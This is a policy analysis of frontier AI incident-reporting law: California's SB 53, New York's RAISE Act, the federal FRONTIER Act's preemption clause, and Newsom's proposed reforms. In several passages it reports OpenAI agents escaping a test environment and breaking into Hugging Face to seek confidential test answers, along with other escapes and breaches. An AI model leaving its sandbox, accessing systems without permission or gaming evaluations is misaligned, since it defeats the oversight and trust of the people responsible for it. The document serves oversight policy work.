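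On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement lacks the force of a regulation, so a court would not have to follow it. The theory also applies poorly to incident reporting, because the FTC polices unfair or deceptive conduct and a developer can tell Cal OES about an incident without deceiving anyone.

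### Could a court strike the state laws down?

The task force's campaign has reached court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The case shows that a lawsuit can weaken a state law without a judgment. However, Colorado retreated towards transparency rules, which already make up most of SB 53.

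No widely reported lawsuit challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's late November account of the campaign describes the suits over Colorado's law but none over these two, and it treats a court ruling on the administration's theories as still to come. The account isn't a full list of cases, so a less prominent challenge may exist. Anyone who sues will likely make two constitutional arguments.

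A developer could challenge the state laws under the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a frontier AI framework similarly compels it to give opinions on a disputed subject, because experts disagree about which AI risks are catastrophic.

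California would reply that courts give governments more room to require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. Developers also choose their own risk thresholds under SB 53, so the state doesn't dictate an opinion. This reply is weaker for the frameworks, which require judgement, than for incident reports, which mostly cover what happened and when. A court could therefore strike down a duty to publish and leave the confidential reports in place. That would reduce public knowledge of frontier models more than it would limit a state's ability to warn federal officials.

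The other argument is that one state should not regulate a national industry. Even when Congress has not acted, the Constitution bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses and from burdening interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. A developer that trains a model in Texas could argue that California is regulating work done in another state.

The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although farmers raise most of those pigs elsewhere. It also rejected a general rule against state laws with effects beyond the state's borders. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike. An incident report can be a few sentences long, so the burden looks small next to the benefit of an early warning.

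### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, to receive the reports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its definition of a critical safety incident on the four kinds of event in the state laws, but removes the injury condition from two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The deception category keeps all its conditions. The bill also widens the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, so the definition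 would probably no longer exclude a $2 billion attack on hospitals in which a criminal gang closely directed a model.

The deadlines would be close to New York's: 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These changes would have made a difference in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That was at least arguably a loss of control, and nobody would have had to prove deception or an increased risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI had enough facts by 21 July, its report would have been due on 24 July, 12 days before the earliest likely deadline in California. The bill doesn't define loss of control either, so OpenAI could still have disputed the term. But many of the 80 or more escapes it later admitted to could have led to reports.

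The required contents of a federal report would be as minimal as those of a state report, but the Under Secretary, unlike Cal OES, could require more by regulation.

Several other duties would give federal officials information that they currently get only if a company or a state chooses to share it:

- Large frontier developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary agreed to.
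- A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. California requires the developer only to keep it.
- The very largest developers would hire federally licensed independent verification organisations, which would have access to unredacted records and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

That last group covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A large frontier developer needs only $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over the same period, so the bill would also reach companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. California and New York exempt such companies from their heavier duties because both states use only revenue to decide who is covered.

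Federal officials might not learn that a half-trained model had gone from eight successful break-ins to 70. The result would still not be an incident, because nobody lost control of the model and it deceived nobody. A quarterly summary might mention it, or an independent verifier might find it in the test records. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These inspections would be more useful than the incident reports for learning about a jump in capability, but developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work.

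The Secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. This would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on that ground. LawAI, a research group on AI law, had called for legislation because officials were acting against a company without due process, under powers never designed for frontier AI.

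Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A report filed ten days late could therefore cost $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

The bill exempts the independent verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its section on incident reports has no such exemption, only an instruction to limit access to people with a need to know, so officials would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to refuse a request for those reports.

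### What section 9 would bar the states from requiring

Section 9(b) would forbid any state to "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315.

California might argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53 from the ban, since developers have had to obey it since January 2026. A court would probably reject that argument. Banning the enforcement of laws, as well as their adoption, makes most sense if the ban covers existing laws, and the sponsors' summary names three of them.

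The ban on state incident reporting is wider than the federal duty that would replace it. It covers safety incidents and any "other events" in a model's development, training or testing that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm. A sudden rise in hacking skill fits that description, so no state could require developers to report it, and they would not have to report it to the Commerce Department as an incident either. The ban also covers AI models generally, including those too small for the federal duties, so a state couldn't require reports on a smaller model like the one involved in Anthropic's breaches.

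The states would keep some powers. Section 9 preserves laws that do not target AI developers, so Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI under California's general unfair competition and nuisance laws could continue. States could still regulate how people use AI systems, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Cal OES could keep its portal open for voluntary reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but the opt-in doesn't extend to Cal OES or the DFS office, which have been preparing to read such reports.

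Whistleblower protections would probably survive too. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports by a developer, and an engineer who writes to CAISI does so on her own behalf. But SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its filing rules, and that protection would mean little once the state could no longer enforce those rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal duties.

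The bill's most serious flaw is its timing. Section 9 would stop the states from enforcing their reporting duties as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the federal channel might not open until 28 August, and the frameworks might not be due until 1 March 2028. For almost six months, a developer might have no duty to tell anyone that a model's weights had been stolen or that it had lost control of a model.

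In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Institute for Security and Technology had raised the same concern about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, warning that Congress could enact preemption quickly while the substantive parts took years to build. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends each state duty only when its federal equivalent takes effect.

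### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The July bill grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models in general, but only for three years. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws.

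| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those on the development of AI models | Those on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Those less protective than the federal law |
| How long | Three years | No end date | No end date known |
| Who receives incident reports | CAISI, with state access | New Under Secretary, with state attorneys general able to opt in | Not yet clear |
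| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Not yet clear |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Not yet clear |

The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have let state attorneys general opt in to receive non-public information and help enforce the law, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", in the words of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

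This did not win over many states. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Opposition also came from both parties in Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

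The July bill covered fewer subjects and dropped the expiry date. These changes would leave a state concerned mainly with frontier models worse off, because the three remaining subjects are the core of its law and the ban on regulating them would be permanent. The narrower scope gained the sponsors some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to preemption in the June draft, backed the bill, according to a Trahan statement on Capitol Releases.

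On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption, so state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by the end of November.

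A federal floor might not preserve California's incident reports. If the new text kept the July bill's definition of an incident and its 72-hour deadline, California's rule would be weaker on both counts and could be preempted, because it allows 15 days and requires a report of stolen weights only if somebody is hurt. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline but shares California's narrower definition. The state laws might survive mainly where they go further than the federal law, for example if a legislature later adopts a stricter requirement. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court compared whole laws or single clauses, and on who decides what counts as more protective.

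Losing a weaker state rule would do little harm to federal visibility if a stronger federal rule were already working. Federal officials would get the report directly and wouldn't need Cal OES to decide to send it.

### The case for one national rule and the case against

The industry's main complaint is having to follow many different laws at once. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that what mattered was a harmonised national approach and that preemption was not an end in itself (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal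 government about $600 billion through 2035.

These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for frontier reporting. About $561 billion of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Requiring a few incident reports from a handful of the world's richest companies would hardly change how quickly a dentist or a haulage firm adopts AI. Small businesses don't train frontier models. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can reuse most of its work.

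Developers would still face some duplication. While trying to contain an incident, a company could have to report it to Cal OES, the DFS office and two Illinois agencies on different schedules. More states may follow, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. A single federal report would also go to the government that runs CAISI and the intelligence agencies, which is probably the best argument for a national rule. Even Fiefia said at the same panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

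He defended the states' role, arguing that they acted when Congress did not and can try out different rules for federal lawmakers to build on. He also argued that a three-year ban could leave states unable to respond to new risks, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". That criticism fits the June draft and applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no end date.

Butler, also on the panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve direct disagreements between state and federal rules. This would suit incident reporting well because a company can report to two governments without breaking either law, so conflicts should be rare.

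States also provide a backup if federal oversight lapses. The revocation of the 2023 order showed how quickly a federal duty can disappear. A statute would be much harder to undo, but the Secretary of Commerce could leave the Under Secretary's post empty, and the Justice Department could decline to enforce the rules. The July bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds, but not lower them. Attorneys general who opted in could still sue over violations, but they couldn't write any regulations left unwritten by the Under Secretary's office.

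### The bill's prospects

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. After the elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, Lau and colleagues report, so they have little reason to accept a federal ceiling now. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

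A Democratic House could pass a floor without Obernolte. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have.

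President Trump has sought a light national standard that removes state rules, but a federal floor would create a new regulator and keep the stricter state laws. He could refuse to sign it, or use his signature to bargain for a ceiling on a few subjects. Incident reporting is a likely candidate because the federal version would be stronger than what the states have. Another serious incident could change the politics quickly. Without one, the most likely outcome for 2027 is no federal statute, which would leave the state duties in force.

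### Accepting federal reports in place of state ones

California has prepared for a federal reporting duty that might take effect without preempting state law. Under the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's own incident rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but they don't have to require any report to California.

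A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to Cal OES. Following the federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident rules, and failing to follow it violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The alternative covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish its framework and send its internal-use summaries to the state.

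Because guidance can qualify, California could make a voluntary federal request enforceable without any action by Congress. Suppose CAISI published guidance asking developers to report all four kinds of incident to it within ten days. If Cal OES designated the guidance and a large developer chose to follow it, CAISI would receive the reports directly, and California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million if the developer failed to file one. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October already ask organisations to share details of control incidents with CAISI, but nothing in public accounts of them suggests a deadline or a list of incidents that matches California's.

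The arrangement works only if a federal agency agrees to write the standard, Cal OES agrees to designate it and a developer chooses it. A developer that wanted one report to satisfy both governments might prefer this arrangement. California would not receive its own copy of the report unless it asked for one.

New York's DFS office has broader power to write rules than Cal OES does, so it could probably accommodate federal reports too, for example by accepting a copy of a federal filing as the state report. There is no equivalent federal report for either state to accept yet.

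### What each outcome would do to the channels

The table treats the July bill as the ceiling and Trahan's November outline as the floor. Her final text could change the last column.

| | No federal statute | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers report to the states, which may pass the reports to federal officials | State duties end at once. Developers report to the Commerce Department once it opens a channel, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive copies | Developers report under a federal minimum. State duties continue only where they are more protective |
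| Published documents | State rules on frameworks and transparency reports continue | Federal rules replace them, but frameworks may not be due for a year | Federal rules set a minimum, and stricter state rules continue |
| Whistleblower channels | State protections continue, including for reports to federal agencies | State protections probably continue, but those tied to state filing rules lose most of their use. The bill adds no federal protection | State protections probably continue. Any federal protection depends on the final text |

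## Which proposed changes would close the gaps?

California could close most of the gaps in its reporting law by amending it, and the recommendations Governor Newsom published on 18 November 2026 would close many of them. With these changes, the law would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it could reveal a jump in a model's abilities before it harms anyone. The main weakness is that federal officials may not see this information, since neither the governor's summary nor press accounts of the recommendations mention a duty to share it with them. The recommendations also have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them.

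### What the proposals ask for

Newsom began the process with an executive order on 18 September, after that summer's AI hacking incidents. He gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including some from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four changes he wanted experts to consider:

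- Frontier companies would each host an independent verification organisation (a "verifier") to carry out regular audits and tests inside their laboratories.
- Their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments would need verification under standards that a verifier considered adequate.
- They would build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a verifier would keep checking that it worked.
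- Critical safety incidents would include losses of control such as the Hugging Face breach.

The state's Government Operations Agency then wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. One of the four, Rob Reich of Stanford University, had been a senior adviser to the federal institute that later became CAISI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters, the main recommendations are:

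- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and licensed verifiers would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical one.
- Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and developers of large systems would have to show that they could carry out such an order.
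- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.
- Whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees.

In July, Arnold and Llerena had proposed a different test, under which the duty to report would depend on how much the information would change what officials know about the risks. Reportable information would include unexpected findings, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also want to give state agencies the power to write detailed rules, investigate incidents and share what they learn.

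OpenAI's request in August was narrower. According to Engadget, it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's own security controls.

In the Carnegie report of 10 November, Ziosi and her co-authors set out broader goals. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Tino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, to OpenAI. Both companies have a direct interest in the outcome.

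All four proposals would rely on state law, so they do equally well on legal durability, the last of the six tests for a substitute. They differ on the other five.

| Test | California's recommendations | Arnold and Llerena | OpenAI's request | Carnegie report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers capability jumps before release | Probably, through verifiers | Yes | No | Possibly, through better evaluation |
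| Arrives in time | 48 hours for critical incidents | Fast for the worst incidents, slower for others | No reporting deadline | No specific deadline |
| Carries enough detail | Verifiers' full findings | Details set by rule or obtained by investigation | No list of contents | "Sufficient information" on serious incidents |
| Reaches federal officials | No federal recipient named in the governor's summary | Yes, through wider sharing | No | No specific route |
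| Someone can enforce and check it | Licensed verifiers and shutdown orders | Investigative powers | A monitoring duty, with no outside check named | Stronger verification |

### Which events would trigger a report

If California adopted the definition Newsom asked for, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, whether or not its agents had deceived it. In his summary of the final recommendations, the governor promises wider reporting but doesn't define the new incidents. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which also published Arnold and Llerena's commentary, called the plan for incident reporting very close to what he would have recommended, but added that much depends on the exact wording of the law. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise.

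If lawmakers removed the injury condition without defining "loss of control", a company could argue that it never lost control of its agents because it could have switched them off at any time. Lawmakers could avoid that argument by listing events that an engineer can recognise, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering a computer system without the owner's permission. The second event would also cover Anthropic's breaches, in which no model escaped from a sandbox.

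OpenAI's wording fits the Hugging Face breach well, because OpenAI's agents got past another company's security to look for confidential test answers. But OpenAI asked only for a duty to monitor models for such conduct, which would not require companies to report what they find. If California adopted the request without widening its reporting rules, OpenAI might notice the next breach sooner but still have no duty to tell Cal OES.

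The half-trained model could break into eight of 100 test programs in March and 70 in May. Arnold and Llerena's plan would require the company to report this result because it is unexpected and shows an advanced hacking ability. Under California's recommendations, the company might not have an incident to report, since the model didn't escape or attack anyone, but a verifier following the training could find the result and tell the state. OpenAI's request wouldn't cover it, because the model attacked only the programs in the test.

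Another proposal addresses growing capabilities more directly. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), an official summary of a proposed ballot initiative, describes a new seven-member state commission that companies would have to notify before expanding an AI system's capabilities. This would work for planned expansions, but a company can't give advance notice of a jump in capabilities it didn't expect.

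SB 53's wording may leave out unfinished models, and if it does, a wider list of incidents wouldn't be enough. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the reporting duty to any model that a frontier developer is training.

Lawmakers could also stop relying on revenue alone to decide which companies have the heavier duties. The Governor of California reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI audits, welcomed a recommendation that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer. This would cover a company that had spent $2 billion training a model but had not yet sold anything. Such a company currently faces no penalty for failing to report an incident.

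### Deadlines and details

The proposed 48-hour deadline is less than a seventh of the present one, but reports would arrive quickly only if the clock started early. Suppose again that an engineer finds suspicious logs on 1 March and the company formally concludes on 20 March that they show a reportable incident. If the clock started when the engineer found the logs, the report would be due on 3 March, a day before New York's. If it started at the formal conclusion, the report would be due on 22 March, 18 days after New York's. California could remove the doubt about when the clock starts by adopting New York's reasonable-belief standard.

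Arnold and Llerena are less concerned with speed. They would require quick reports of the most severe incidents but think events like the Hugging Face breach could be reported later, so that the company can contain the problem first. The two approaches are compatible if the first report can be short. A federal official who knew within 48 hours that agents had escaped could warn other organisations at once and wait a month for the technical account.

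A full account matters more when the public already knows about an incident. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so a report to Cal OES two days later would have added little if it contained only the four items SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena would also want officials to learn how the developer detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, what safeguards it would add before testing resumed, and what it still didn't understand. They also argue that mandatory reporting is fairer, because under a voluntary system the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

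No list of questions will fit every incident, so they also want officials to have investigative powers. California's recommendations seem to provide these only in part. Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance after each emergency shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But most incidents won't lead to a shutdown order. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but Cal OES would still have needed a way to make the company answer questions.

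The proposed disclosure of computing power would restore a little of the reporting on computing clusters under the 2023 federal order. If a developer doubled the computing power it used to automate its own research, officials would have a reason to ask whether its models had become much better at that work. The figure would be only indirect evidence of improvement, because a developer can also use more computing power on automation that works badly.

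### Independent verifiers

Developers can report less by assessing less. Verifiers could make this harder by testing models throughout training, which would produce results whether or not the company wanted them. UA.News reports that verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. By contrast, OpenAI could restrict what the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach examined.

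Verifiers need independence as well as access. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Under the recommendations, the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or expert enough. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

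Having the state assign verifiers would be the stronger protection. A verifier that could lose a client by reporting bad news has a reason to soften it, even if doing so risks its licence. But Bullock noted that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and who pays the verifiers. Companies have the most reason to lobby over those decisions.

The power to order a shutdown depends on this information too. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. A verifier's test records might provide enough evidence for such an order, but a short incident report rarely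 would.

### Sending the information to Washington

If California adopted the recommendations without changing its sharing rules, federal officials might not receive its most useful documents. SB 53's sharing clause leaves out internal-use summaries, and it doesn't cover verifiers' findings because they don't exist yet. A federal official might therefore receive five sentences about an incident but not the test results that explained it, which a state office would hold.

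The Legislature could fix this with a simple amendment that adds the summaries and the verifiers' findings to the sharing clause and requires Cal OES to send CAISI anything that suggests a sharp rise in dangerous capabilities. The amendment could also set a deadline, such as two working days. Cal OES could sign an agreement with CAISI on how to transmit, store and protect the documents.

But state lawmakers can't make CAISI read what it receives. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need enough staff to process the information and will probably rely on outside auditors for some of the work. CAISI has a small budget and has lost staff, so monthly deliveries of raw test records could overwhelm it. A short summary from a verifier, with the records available on request, would be more useful.

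In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors describe another way for state reporting to inform Washington, seeing SB 53 as an experiment whose results can support federal policy. Over two years, for instance, Congress might learn which kinds of report had been useful. That would help lawmakers write a better federal statute, but it would not give CAISI prompt warning of a dangerous model.

### What a state cannot supply

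Better drafting can fix the reporting triggers, report contents, deadlines, audits and sharing rules, but it can't give a state the federal government's intelligence, national-security powers or reach over companies outside its borders.

Federal intelligence can change what a developer's report means. Suppose a developer tells California that its unreleased model can break into a certain make of industrial controller. Federal analysts may know that a foreign military has been looking for a way into the same controllers, and Cal OES may not. Some state security staff hold clearances, but federal agencies decide what to show them. On its own, the state has only the company's information, so even a well-staffed state office would need to pass the report to federal analysts.

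States also lack the federal government's national-security powers. California could not have imposed June's export controls on Anthropic's models, and it can't direct military cyber defences or negotiate with another government about a dangerous model. The proposed shutdown power would give the state a way to act on an alarming report, but it would be a blunt response to a risk that mainly concerned foreign users.

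The limited geographic reach of state laws is less of a problem for now. The California governor's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies as based in the state, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). But a company could train a model in Texas and have no office or customers in California. California would then have little legal basis to demand its reports, and New York's law would not apply either if no part of the work or service was in New York. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have covered that company, because it applied to US companies wherever they were. More state laws would narrow this gap but not close it, and none would give officials a complete list of who can train a frontier model.

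### Cost, volume and security

Reporting more incidents would take the largest developers little staff time. If OpenAI had spent 20 hours reporting each of 80 escapes, roughly the number it has admitted to, it would have spent 1,600 hours in total, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Verification would cost much more than reporting, because verifiers would need skilled staff inside the laboratories. The recommendations would also add a surcharge to verifiers' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing programme. The surcharge may be good policy, but it would make verification more expensive without improving it.

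A stronger objection is that officials might receive so many reports that they missed the important ones. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report less urgent matters at regular intervals, which METR also favours because it removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. They also suggest that agencies use their rulemaking power to stop requiring reports of events they have come to understand well, and that companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems isn't punished for finding them. Anonymised reports would work for studying trends but not for early warning, because federal officials would need to know which company has the dangerous model in order to contact it.

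The security objection gets stronger as reports become more detailed. A few sentences about an escape would be little use to a spy, but a verifier's unredacted findings could describe working attacks and weaknesses in a company's defences. California would collect these findings from several developers, which would make its systems an attractive target. To reduce the risk, officials could read the most sensitive records on the verifier's systems and keep only a summary. Lawmakers would also need to update the public records exemption, which doesn't mention verifiers' findings.

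### Conflicting rules and cooperation between states

Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 because they preferred uniform federal rules, The San Francisco Standard reported. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the law had some thoughtful provisions, but that the "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for more states, rather than Congress, to take the lead. Anthropic's Jack Clark supported the law but called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

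California's expert working group answered this objection before the law passed, arguing that carefully targeted state rules could make compliance easier, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. That prediction has been fair so far for incident reporting, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically and a company can use the same test to decide whether an event qualifies in all three. OpenAI has also changed its position, describing state laws in its August request as the foundation for a possible national standard.

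But if California alone widened its definition, the states would no longer share one. After an escape that hurt nobody, a developer would have to report to California within 48 hours but might not have to report to New York or Illinois. The laws wouldn't conflict, but complying with them would take more work. The other states could copy California's new wording, and New York might be able to do so by regulation. A common reporting form would also reduce the work, even if the deadlines differed.

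The states could also share the work of reading reports. New York's law should allow the state to share reports with Cal OES. California's law allows sharing with "appropriate" state agencies, but that might mean only California's own agencies, so the Legislature should explicitly include other states. If the states agreed that one of them would forward important reports to CAISI, federal officials would have a single contact and receive fewer duplicates.

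In the best-known joint effort so far, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three laws, asked the leading AI companies on 4 September to negotiate a safety pact called the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Third parties would verify it independently, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers stressed that the pact would not replace government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology. As KTVU describes it, the proposal doesn't commit the states to sharing reports or the companies to filing any. But the three lawmakers have shown that they are willing to act together, and they could draft matching amendments the same way.

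### When the law could change

Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session in September. After he released the recommendations, AVERI urged him to call one or use his existing powers, arguing that frontier AI was "not waiting on the legislative calendar". By the start of December, he was not publicly known to have called a session. The recommendations were not yet in a bill, because California legislators could not start proposing new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters.

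Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports the proposed changes and promised to work with the Legislature from January on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority. Anthropic was also encouraged by the report. Cuéllar, who gave the company's response, had co-led the state's expert working group. Wiener has been elected to Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

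Even with this support, the changes could take a year or more. A California bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. The Legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but the state would still need time to license verifiers. The wider incident definition and the sharing clause don't depend on licensed verifiers, so lawmakers could pass them first.
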